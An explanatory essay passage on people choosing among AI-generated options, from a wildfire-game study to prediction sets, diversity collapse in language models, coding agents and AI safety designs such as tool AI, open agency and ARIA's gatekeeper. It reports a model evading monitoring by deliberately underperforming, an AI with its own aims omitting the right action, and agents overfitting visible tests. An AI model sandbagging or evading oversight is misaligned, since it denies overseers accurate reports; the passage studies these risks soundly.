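The game is played on a grid of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and then fire may spread from the remaining burning tiles to their neighbours. Tiles that the AI has ruled out appear faded. The number of trees on a healthy tile shows how easily it catches fire. If a tile has a 50% chance of catching fire from each burning neighbour and has two of them, its overall chance is 75%. A burning tile goes out after three turns if the player doesn't put it out first. The final score is the number of healthy tiles left.

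The researchers recruited 1,600 people online. After a tutorial and a short comprehension test, each person played ten games, for a total of 16,000. The researchers tested about 40 values of ε, most of them between 0 and 0.3, with 400 games at each value, and assigned games to players at random. Players earned £9 an hour, and the best-scoring 10% received double. The AI had trained on 150,000 simulated games, always playing alone.

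Players did best with ε between 0.08 and 0.12. Their results were 29.65% better than those of unaided players and 2.31% better than the AI's. These percentages refer to the number of tiles lost, with slightly less weight on later losses. If unaided players lost 50 tiles on average, the results would look roughly like this:

| Who chooses | Tiles lost |
|---|---|
| Player alone | 50.0 |
| AI alone | 36.0 |
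| Player choosing from the AI's set | 35.2 |

On this scale, the AI alone saves 14 tiles, and the player's choice saves less than one more. So almost all of the 30% improvement comes from the AI preventing bad moves, and only the 2.31% is evidence that human choice improves on the AI alone.

That smaller figure is fairly uncertain. The reported p-value of 0.01 implies a plausible range of about 0.6% to 4%. The researchers also chose the best range of ε using the same games in which they measured the gain, which tends to exaggerate it. They had grouped the values up to 0.3 into about six ranges, and a strict correction for comparing that many would raise the p-value to about 0.06. But players also beat the AI at several other values of ε, which would be unlikely by luck alone. A new set of games with ε fixed at 0.10 would settle the question.

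### What the players added

The theory behind the system assumes that a person may know things the AI doesn't. The researchers' examples are a doctor who has talked with the patient, a scout who has watched a young athlete, and an officer who knows which resources are available in a disaster. The AI works from a simplified description of the situation, so the action it ranks highest may be wrong for a reason the person can see.

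In the game, though, players had no such advantage. The AI received the state of the game, and the study mentions nothing that only the players could see. So they must have improved on the AI by correcting its mistakes about information that both had. For example, when the AI rates two tiles almost equally, a player looking at the map may notice that a fire is about to reach a dense patch of forest.

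Another possible explanation is that any reasonable second opinion would have helped. Before the main study, the researchers tested the system on simulated players that followed simple rules, such as putting out the fire with the densest healthy forest around it. These players also did best with ε between 0 and 0.3. If they beat the AI too, the gain does not depend on human judgement. Another useful comparison would be a program that picks at random from each action set.

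A better test of the theory would give players information that the AI lacks. For example, the screen could show the wind direction while the AI's estimates ignored it. If people can add what a model leaves out, the gain should be much larger than 2%, and the best ε should be higher.

### When the score is incomplete

Players and the AI had the same goal, to save as many tiles as possible, and everyone knew how the game was scored. Losing a tile at most reduced a player's chance of a bonus. Doctors in Toronto made different choices when a real patient was waiting, so fire commanders might also use an action set differently in a real fire.

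A real commander also cares about more than the area burned. Suppose one tile contains a village, and saving it means losing ten more tiles of forest. The commander saves the village, but the algorithm records a worse result. If this happens often, the algorithm will move towards a smaller ε and leave commanders less room to make such choices. Tuning ε on an incomplete score therefore works against the main reason for consulting people, which is that they know about objectives the model leaves out.

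*Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) proposed sets of near-equivalent treatments for a different purpose. The treatments in a set have similar expected results on a measure such as survival, so doctors and patients can also consider side effects and personal preferences. For that purpose, the margin should depend on how much of the measured outcome people would give up for other things, which the bandit algorithm can't learn from the score. Planners could instead ask commanders to rate the outcomes of past fires and tune ε on those ratings.

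### When the set leaves out the right action

A person who must choose from a set of labels will fail whenever the set omits the correct one, even if they would have chosen correctly alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024). It can be common even when the system improves average accuracy.

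For example, a person might label 76 of 100 images correctly without help. The sets leave out the correct label for five images, three of which the person would have got right. For the other 95 images, the sets help the person get 15 more right. Accuracy rises from 76% to 88%, but the system causes three mistakes that the person would not have made alone. If each image were a patient, those three patients would be worse off because of the system.

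The harm is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same person answering the same question both with and without the set. Straitouri and colleagues show that the estimate depends on what one assumes. If shortening a list that contains the correct label never turns a right answer into a wrong one, the harm in the example is exactly 3%, but this assumption cannot be tested. Under the weaker, testable assumption that shorter lists help on average, the harm can only be narrowed to between 3% and 25%. The upper figure also counts the 22 images that the person got wrong alone even though the set contained the correct label.

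They also developed a method for keeping harm below a chosen limit. It needs only answers that people gave without help, so a hospital could check a system before using it. Tests on data from two earlier studies showed a trade-off between accuracy and harm. Larger sets exclude fewer correct answers, but people find it harder to choose from them.

Leaving out the best action is less harmful in the wildfire game, because the player can still take the next best one and may get another chance next turn. But the ε rule has no equivalent of the 90% guarantee for prediction sets. That guarantee relies on examples with known correct labels, and the correct moves for a wildfire aren't known.

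Raising ε is also a poor way to correct a serious mistake by the AI. Suppose the best move in the earlier table is really D, because putting out that fire would limit the total loss to 17 tiles. The player can take D only if ε is at least 0.70, which also allows C and any other tile that scores 0.30 or more. The set always consists of the top part of the AI's ranking, so it can't include D without everything ranked above it. MGA avoids this problem by searching for plans that differ from each other, although it too will miss a good plan if the model greatly overestimates its cost.

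The AI is most likely to make serious mistakes in unusual situations, where people's own knowledge may also be most valuable. Cresswell and colleagues found that their classifier was especially bad at recognising a few objects, including bandages, batteries and buckets. People who saw its sets tended to do worse on these objects than people without help, even though they were free to ignore the sets. An AI with aims of its own could do more damage by deliberately leaving out the right action.

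The researchers could use their data to estimate how often the wildfire system excludes a better move. They would find moves in the unaided games that the system would have blocked at ε = 0.10, then simulate the rest of each fire many times with the player's move and many times with the AI's top-ranked move. If some blocked moves led to much better results, the researchers could check what the situations had in common and allow a wider choice of moves in similar ones.

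The image experiment gives reason to doubt that letting people freely leave the set would improve average results. But average accuracy weights every mistake equally, and in a real emergency one blocked action could matter more than many small errors. A fire service could let commanders override the set if they give a reason, then review how those decisions turned out. Requiring a reason should discourage commanders from leaving the set on a whim, while still letting one who can see the village act to save it.

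## Choosing among plans written by language models

Players of the wildfire game chose from a fixed list of burning tiles. When someone asks a language model to plan a trip or fix a program, there is no such list, so the model has to both produce the options and describe them. The person choosing relies on the model to offer plans that really differ and to mention each plan's problems.

### How similar the answers are

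Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. A program turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For two answers with lists a and b, it calculated:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, while answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two models wrote an identical motto.

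Unrelated requests are a weak comparison, though, because any two slogans for the same phone case share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves, but less than that study's figures suggest.

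Jiang and colleagues also didn't ask people the same questions, and people use the cliché "time is a river" too. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) did compare research ideas from AI with human papers in the same areas. The AI ideas scored 0.554 on its measure of breadth, 7.5% below the human papers' 0.599. Mixing ideas from different models raised the AI score only to 0.570. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also found that asking several of 12 leading models for hypotheses added little variety.

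Even a modest loss of variety can ruin a short list of plans. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time. If a model proposes the same plan 80% of the time, there is a 33% chance that five separate requests will all return that plan.

### Why training narrows the options

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Raters tend to prefer familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they do so even when the alternatives are equally correct.

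The usual method rewards high ratings and penalises departures from the base model. With p₀(y) for the base model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose three plans are equally good and raters prefer one to another only because it is more familiar, so that r(y) = a × log p₀(y). The trained model's probabilities are then proportional to p₀(y) raised to the power 1 + a/β. If the base model proposes the plans 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and a equals β, the trained model proposes them 66%, 24% and 10% of the time. If a is three times β, the shares are 87%, 11% and 2%, so the trained model rarely proposes the third plan even though it is as good as the others.

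Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, attribute the loss of variety to the form of the penalty, which gives majority opinions too much weight. Their modified penalty lets developers control variety separately, and it improved accuracy on hard problems when the model could make several attempts.

Further training can greatly reduce the measured variety of a model's answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared two versions of a Qwen model on 200 questions, with ten answers to each. The base version's answers fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the further-trained version's into 3.58. Answers were grouped by shared word pairs, so some of the difference is only in wording.

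Some of the lost variety also came from poor answers. In a test of Llama 3 models, *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found that the base version was 3.15 times as diverse as the trained version, but the trained version scored 5.95 times as high for quality. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a study in which models trained on preferences kept more variety among their good answers. A base model that produces many bad plans is not much help to a planner, who needs different plans that would work.

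### Different words for the same plan

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, separated wording from method in mathematics, where the distinction is fairly clear. They asked people whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. Standard measures of diversity were often wrong, because rewriting an equation could make two solutions that used the same method score as more different than two that used different methods.

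They then examined training methods that reward variety. The table shows the average number of approaches a small Qwen model used across 16 correct solutions to a problem.

| Training | Distinct approaches |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 2.30 |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 1.79 |
| Also rewarded for varied wording | 1.52 |
| Also rewarded for varied equations | 1.88 |
| Also rewarded for varied approaches, as judged by another model | 1.43 |

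The reward for wording increased variety in wording, but about 81% of the gain came from solutions that used the same approach. The reward for approaches did even worse. The small model learned to produce solutions that the judging model counted as different, but the number of approaches fell according to a second judge that was not used in training.

MGA has a milder form of this problem. The search in Bochum added idle boilers because installed capacity counted as a difference between plans. Anyone can spot an idle boiler by looking up how much heat it produces, but deciding whether two written plans really differ takes judgement, and an AI judge can be fooled.

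### Ways to get more variety

The simplest way to get more varied answers from a language model is to ask for several together. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) found that asking for a list, or making a series of requests that build on each other, always gave more variety than making separate requests, though separate requests gave the most consistent quality.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, in which the user asks a model for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found this no better than asking for all the answers. *Sample What You Say* (2026) got little benefit with a very small model, though the method's developers report larger gains with larger models.

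Rewording the request also has a limited effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or the obvious answer, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase.

A more promising method is to vary the outline before the model writes anything in full. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini on writing tasks:

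| Method | Diversity score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 4.96 | 8.59 |
| Verbalized sampling | 4.69 | 8.71 |
| Different outlines first | 8.71 | 8.73 |

The method did not reduce the quality of writing, but nobody yet knows whether the same is true of plans that have to work in practice. It resembles the original form of MGA, which moved away from what earlier plans had relied on. Someone planning an office move could ask a model for three outlines, one that keeps the current building, one that rents and one in which most staff work from home, before having it fill in the details.

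### Whether people notice a bad plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks and an assistant based on GPT-3.5, already an old model. The assistant wrote a plan and carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could only watch. Before the plan ran, everyone said whether they trusted it to produce the right outcome.

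These are the results for the 63 people who could only watch:

| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan (1–5) | People who trusted it | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trust averaged 86% for the three flawed plans and 87% for the three good ones. People trusted the currency plan, which never worked, almost as much as the alarm plan, which nearly always worked.

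The mistake in the currency plan was hard to see. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so the assistant left one out. The tutorial had explained this rule, but a plan that breaks it still reads well. The experiment therefore tested people's knowledge of the software as well as their judgement of plans. The researchers' ratings did not reliably predict the outcome either. The credit card plan usually worked despite its flaw, and the trip to Japan failed because the assistant chose an unsuitable itinerary while carrying out a good plan.

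Letting people edit the plans raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But among people who could not correct the actions afterwards, it lowered success on the alarm task from 95% to 75%, and average plan quality fell slightly. Checking each action helped most on the trip task, where success rose from 6% to 23%, because people could see when the assistant chose the wrong itinerary. Overall, between 47% and 56% of results were correct in each group, and the groups did not differ significantly.

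Participants earned only five pence extra for each good plan or correct result, so they had little reason to check carefully. A newer model would also make fewer simple mistakes, which would improve the results but not necessarily make people better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

Two attempts to improve how people review plans had disappointing results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) asked some of its 214 participants to identify a plan's hidden assumptions before judging it. This group missed the fewest planted errors, but the difference was significant only against the group that answered "what if" questions. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, its feedback was less accurate than that of people who got no questions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested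 a display that listed a task's requirements and the AI's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Whether people pick the better plan

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) studied how people choose between two plans, which is a different task from approving one. Language models wrote two plans for each of 300 mathematics and trivia questions. The 126 participants said which plan they thought would help them more, then were randomly assigned one of the two to follow. The researchers counted a plan as more helpful if people who followed it were faster and more accurate.

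The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one 52% of the time in mathematics and 56% in trivia, compared with 50% for random choice. When a GPT-4o agent followed the plans, the one most people preferred was better for the agent 55% of the time in mathematics and 49% in trivia, so people were no better at picking a plan for an AI to carry out.

These figures probably understate people's ability a little. On average, only about seven people followed each plan, so the researchers sometimes misidentified the better one. If one plan gives the right answer 90% of the time and another 70%, the first will tie or do worse about a quarter of the time with seven attempts each. But people also did about as well when they followed the plan they had rejected as when they followed the one they had chosen, and this result doesn't depend on identifying the better plan.

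They tended to prefer short plans, and for trivia also plans that repeated words from the question. A tidy layout could also mislead them. In one case everyone rejected a correct mathematics plan with an unnecessary last step in favor of a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer. Other faults appeared only when a plan was carried out, such as a search that led to an irrelevant page. A quick trial of each plan would reveal such faults, but that is possible only when a trial requires few resources and can be undone.

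### When several answers disagree

Showing several answers at once lets people check them without outside help. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), participants compared the answers with each other, but seeing several had no significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable they found the system. They did not always take disagreement between answers as a bad sign, especially when they had asked for advice.

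Two different holiday itineraries can both be good, so disagreement between plans may simply mean that there is a real choice. But if the plans give different departure times for the same train, at least one is wrong, and the reader has reason to look up the time. A useful display would mark such factual contradictions to distinguish them from differences in what the plans recommend.

Agreement among a model's answers is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems, because similar answers tend to share the same mistakes. In *The Alignment Tax*, all ten answers from the trained model fell into a single group for 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model. Training that makes answers more alike therefore also removes some of the disagreement that could alert a reader to a mistake.

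### What a description leaves out

In San Francisco's tool for school zones, a language model translated people's requests, but a separate program drew the maps and calculated the numbers beside them. When a language model writes a plan, it usually also writes the description of that plan.

That description may leave out things the user needs to know. Coding agents summarise their earlier work during long jobs to save space, and OpenAI says these summaries can leave out why a fix failed. Its model GPT-6 Astra can now keep notes instead in Codex, the company's coding agent.

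Suppose 30% of an agent's attempts run into an obstacle, and a user accepts only attempts whose descriptions mention none. If the descriptions mention 80% of the obstacles, 8% of the accepted attempts will have a hidden one. If they mention only half, 18% will. When the user compares several attempts, one with an unreported obstacle also looks better than one whose obstacle is reported, so the user may choose it because of the omission.

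Reading the model's reasoning does not reliably reveal what is missing. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found that model's written reasoning substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In some tests designed to provoke evasion, it avoided detection by deliberately underperforming. These results don't mean its ordinary descriptions are deceptive, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in testing does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

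*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined 71 cases in which someone reviewed an agent's programming work that contained a hidden defect. Reviewers did extra checks in more than 90% of cases, but they produced evidence that exposed the defect in only 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26. Most of the failures therefore came from checking the wrong thing rather than from misunderstanding the relevant evidence.

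A menu should therefore show records that the model did not write, such as which files changed, which commands failed and which tests ran. These records don't exist until the agent has attempted the plan, and as the trip to Japan showed, the agent may carry out a good plan badly.

### Choosing among a coding agent's attempts

Coding agents now let people choose at two points. Before work starts, an agent can draft a plan for the user to change or approve. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) calls this co-planning and reports developers drafting plans with agents or giving them partial solutions to build on. After an agent has made several attempts at the same task, the user or another program can pick one.

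In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of developers said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step, and 70.1% said they were very attentive when an agent asked for permission. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 41% of developers used different models for different stages, such as planning and writing the code. None of these figures measures how people choose among several attempts. *ParallelPilot* (2026) interviewed 14 developers with long experience of running several AI sessions at once, but those sessions may have been working on different tasks. The companies that run coding agents could provide the missing data, because they can see which attempt a user keeps and whether the user later undoes it.

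Good selection could greatly improve results. *FunDM* (2026) used 100 programming tasks with about eight attempts at each. Picking attempts at random would solve 55 tasks on average, while a perfect selector would solve all 100. The gap is wide partly because the paper included only tasks with at least one successful and one failed attempt. Lee and colleagues also found that, with the same number of solutions to choose from, selection gave better results when the solutions covered more approaches.

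Where a reliable test exists, it should be used to choose among the plans. For example, tests can show whether a program works, and a person reading eight versions will probably choose less well than the tests would. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, reports that extra attempts often raise success rates when automatic tests are available, but that voting among answers or scoring them with another model often stops helping as the number of answers grows.

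But attempts can also fit the tests too closely. In *AgentSWE* (2026), AI systems improved other agents and kept whichever version did best on a set of visible cases. Across 25 runs, the chosen versions gained 13.1 points on those cases but only 1.8 on cases held back for a final check. In nine runs, scores rose on the visible cases but fell on the held-back ones. The remedy is to keep some tests hidden from both the agent and the selection process.

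When several attempts pass every test and really fix the problem, the test results are no help in choosing among them. Suppose a shop's website crashes when a customer enters a foreign address, and three of an agent's eight attempts to fix it pass every test. One adds a two-line special case, one rewrites the address form, and one sends addresses to an outside company for checking. The first is quick but will need attention again when the shop expands, the second will take longer to review, and the third shares customers' data. The owner has to decide how much each of these drawbacks matters, and can do so only if the descriptions of the attempts mention them.

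## Human choice from AI-made plans as a safety measure

In the cases so far, people were asked to choose because they knew things a model left out. Some AI safety researchers also propose having people choose, but for a different reason. They worry that a very capable AI could pursue a badly chosen goal, and they expect it to do less damage if it only proposes plans and a person decides which to carry out.

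### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky described an early version of the idea in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, where he explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the institute. The institute wanted to work out safe goals for a future superhuman AI, and Karnofsky thought it had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. A tool calculates which action would score highest, as an agent does, but reports the result instead of carrying out the action. Its report includes the action's likely effects and other actions that would also score highly, which are essentially near-optimal alternatives.

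Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the suggestion. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate calculating from acting in nearly all software, and that a program that only reports its results has no goal it could advance by deceiving the user.

He also had little faith in proofs of safety. He thought the chance of disaster would exceed 90% even if 100 experts had checked a proof that an AI's goals were safe, because the definition of safety or the AI's picture of the world could be wrong. He preferred designs that people could test and correct as they went.

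Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that "just show people the plan" is much harder to program than it sounds. The program has to select one report from many, so someone must define what makes a report good. A pleasant falsehood scores well if the test is user satisfaction, while a report judged on accuracy can cause what it predicts, as when a forecast that a bank will fail starts a run on the bank.

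Yudkowsky added that people can't check some plans at all. If an AI says a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, a doctor can't confirm this by reading the sequence. He also pointed out that much software acts without asking, because asking is slow. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in a fraction of a second. AI coding agents, which edit files and run commands themselves, have since strengthened this point.

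A tool that proposes plans seems safer than an agent that carries them out, because a bad plan has no effect if the person rejects it. But this protection depends on the quality of the tool's report and the person's ability to judge it. Few plans are as easy to check as a driving route, where the driver can tell that a street is flooded.

### Separate planners, critics and agents

*The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) proposes dividing the work among multiple AI systems. People give a goal to several planning models, which write different plans. Other models compare and criticise the plans to help with selection. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with fixed budgets and deadlines, while independent monitors check the results so the plan can change.

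Most plans are thrown away, so a bad one causes harm only if it survives criticism. The planners must also write their plans out in full, because other systems will carry them out. Drexler suggests rejecting any plan that is poorly explained.

He thinks the method suits projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, which already involve many specialists and happen in stages. A single system is better for driving a car, which requires fast decisions. People already use AI in roughly this way when they ask for several holiday plans and then let a program make the bookings.

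One objection to the approach is that a planner capable of designing a new drug may also be able to write a harmful plan that the other systems accept. Dividing the roles limits what the planner can do directly, but not what it can propose. The design therefore depends heavily on critic systems that make different mistakes from the planner, so using two copies of one model in different roles would not be enough.

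### Proofs against a specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter check than criticism. A world model predicts what a plan would do, a specification states what counts as safe, and a verifier proves that the plan meets the specification according to the world model. The proof is about the plan, so it doesn't depend on how the AI that wrote the plan works or on anyone understanding that AI.

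Nobody knows exactly how the world works, so the verifier can test a plan against a whole set of world models, M. With x for the plan and δ for the highest acceptable risk, the requirement is:

P(harm from x, according to m) ≤ δ, for every model m in M

If δ is 1%, a plan with a risk of 0.4% in one model and 0.8% in another passes. A plan with risks of 0.1% and 3% fails, although it looks safer in the first model.

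An analyst can add a safety requirement to the model's other constraints before running the usual search for near-optimal alternatives, so that every plan presented meets the same safety standard.

The proof is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for this. If the model has at most a probability e of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least:

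(1 − e)ⁿ

If an AI system has a 0.1% chance of error each day, the chance of no error is 99.3% over a week but only 69% over a year. One proposal is therefore to approve the system for a limited period, watch for signs that its model is wrong, and keep a simple backup ready to take over. This is practical for software that controls a power grid, but a council that has approved a power station can't quickly switch to a different one.

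Writing the specification is also difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide, from none to a complete account of what people want in every situation. Engineers already write limited ones, such as rules that keep a robot from hitting anything. A rule against "harmful" advice from a chatbot would be far harder to write, partly because people disagree about what is harmful.

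Karnofsky's objection to proofs applies here too, because even a perfect proof gives no protection if the specification is wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges this risk but argues that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that outsiders can challenge those assumptions more easily when they are written down. This helps with public plans, because residents who can't follow a proof can still read a list of what the plan must avoid and notice what is missing.

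### What became of ARIA's gatekeeper

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, had sketched a similar scheme in 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, written under his online name, davidad. He still considers the ARIA programme an open agency architecture.

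In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set out the original plan to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only within agreed limits. Groups of stakeholders would discuss which risks were acceptable, use bargaining methods to settle their differences, and decide whether each new system should go ahead. The programme aimed to demonstrate this in an area such as balancing an electricity grid or managing supply chains.

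The programme has since changed direction. ARIA (2025) said it had dropped a planned machine-learning project because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same capabilities soon. Ammann's revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) moves the £18 million set aside for that project into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

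According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now focuses on cybersecurity and is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. It cancelled a second round of funding for physical systems such as power grids, but the first-round projects will finish. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, but he remains an adviser. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

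The change makes sense for ARIA because secure software is much easier to specify than a safe energy system. The cybersecurity projects will show whether AI can produce useful proofs, but they won't show whether people choose well among plans that have passed. The revised plan still lists as a later goal planning tools whose recommendations come with guarantees, including tools for electricity networks.

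Ammann also gives people a somewhat different job, in which they would spend their time on the specification and its assumptions, and much less on individual plans. The aim is for AI to work safely in areas that now need a person to supervise every step.

### Five steps from request to action

Despite their differences, the proposals follow much the same sequence:

| Step | Tool AI | Open agency | Guaranteed safe AI |
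|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | One program scores possible actions | Several models write plans | Any AI may write the plan |
| Check | The user reads the report | Independent models criticise the plans | A verifier tests the plan against a specification |
| Show | The best action and other good ones | Written plans and comparisons | A proof or a limit on the risk |
| Choose | The user | People, helped by the critics | Stakeholders set the limits and approve the system |
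| Act | The user or another program | Separate agents with limited tasks | The approved system, with a monitor and a backup |

Only tool AI clearly requires a person to choose each action. The other two rely more on checks before and after the choice. All three can fail in ways that offering more plans would not fix.

### A harm that every option shares

Suppose a town asks an AI for cheaper ways to supply drinking water. The specification limits the bacteria and chemicals in water leaving the treatment works. The AI offers five plans with different pumps, reservoirs and prices, but all of them take water from a new river. That water is more corrosive than the current supply and will dissolve lead from the old pipes in people's homes. Every plan still meets the specification, which does not cover what happens after the water leaves the works.

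If each of five plans had an independent 20% chance of a hidden harm, the chance that all five had one would be only 0.03%. But if the harm comes from a shared assumption that has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that they all have it is 20%, however many plans there are.

One answer is to get options from models built on different assumptions. A second team might model the water as it comes out of the tap. If each team has a 20% chance of missing the problem and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. In practice, their mistakes will often be related. If the second team misses half of what the first misses, both will miss the problem 10% of the time. Using different language models may not help much, since they tend to give similar answers.

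Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications and having an AI look for cases where they conflict. In the town, one such case would be river water that is safe at the treatment works but unsafe at the tap. Showing the council this conflict would be more useful than showing it a sixth plan.

Another approach is to make the specification cautious. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the 2024 paper, gives an example from biology. Predicting exactly how a virus will affect a person is hopeless, but it may be possible to check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. Banning every virus that might do so would block dangerous ones, but also some useful gene therapies. A cautious specification for the town might similarly ban all new water sources, including some safe ones.

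Neither method will find a harm that nobody has thought of. To find such a harm, the town needs to show the plans to people with different kinds of knowledge, such as a plumber who has worked in its older houses. If the plumber recognises the problem, the council must also be free to reject all five plans.

### Choosing the best plan also selects mistakes

People can't see how good a plan really is, only how good it looks. With V for its true value and E for the judge's error, the apparent value is:

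S = V + E

Suppose a plan's true value V and the judge's error E are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. A plan can then look good because it is good or because the judge has overrated it, and on average each accounts for half of its apparent advantage. If a plan looks 10 points better than average, the best estimate is that it is 5 points better.

More options increase both parts. If V and E each have a standard deviation of 1, the results are:

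| Plans compared | Apparent advantage of the winner | True advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The winner from 1,000 plans is worse than it looked, but still much better than the winner from five. Under these assumptions, searching through more plans is worthwhile.

The danger comes from rare, large errors. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a hidden flaw that makes it look better than all the others, perhaps because it saves money by omitting emergency supplies. A person who picks the best-looking of five plans has a 0.5% chance of choosing such a plan. With 1,000 plans, the chance is 63%.

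A general formula describes how far choosing the best of n plans moves the result away from a plan picked blindly. Suppose u is the winner's position among all the plans the AI might write, running from 0 for the worst-looking to 1 for the best-looking. The winner of n independent draws has this position with density n × uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives:

ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The limit is 0 for one plan, about 0.81 for five and 5.9 for 1,000. The divergence grows slowly because it is an average. With n plans, a rare flaw can become up to n times as likely, so a small divergence does not rule out a large increase in the chance of one kind of disaster.

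Better judging reduces the problem. In the normal example, averaging two judges with independent errors lowers the share of the advantage due to error from 50% to 33%, and averaging ten lowers it to 9%. But if the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten lowers it only to 45%. Asking one more expert from a different field may therefore help more than asking nine more from the same field as the first.

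Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a plan can satisfy completely, because a measure that normally tracks harm can stop doing so once an AI optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the town requires lead below a fixed limit, there is no benefit in searching further once a plan meets it. An AI told to make measured lead as low as possible will keep finding plans with lower readings, and some of those readings may be low only because the measurements are wrong. Slack in a near-optimal search has a similar effect on cost, because every plan within the budget qualifies.

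### Whoever makes the menu can steer the choice

Political scientists were studying menu control long before AI could write plans. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fixed fallback applies.

Suppose a voter wants a budget of 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the voter rejects the proposed budget, the fallback is 50. The voter will accept anything up to 150, since 150 and 50 are equally far from 100. An official who wants to spend as much as possible can therefore get almost 50% more than the voter wants, without lying or hiding anything.

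Offering several options may not help. If the official offers 140, 145 and 150, the voter takes 140. The voter has a real choice and chooses well, but the official still gets a large budget. If someone else can add an option at 110, the voter takes that instead, so one independent proposal helps the voter more here than any number of further proposals from the official.

A better fallback also weakens the official. The voter will accept at most 110 when the fallback is 90, but up to 200 when it is zero.

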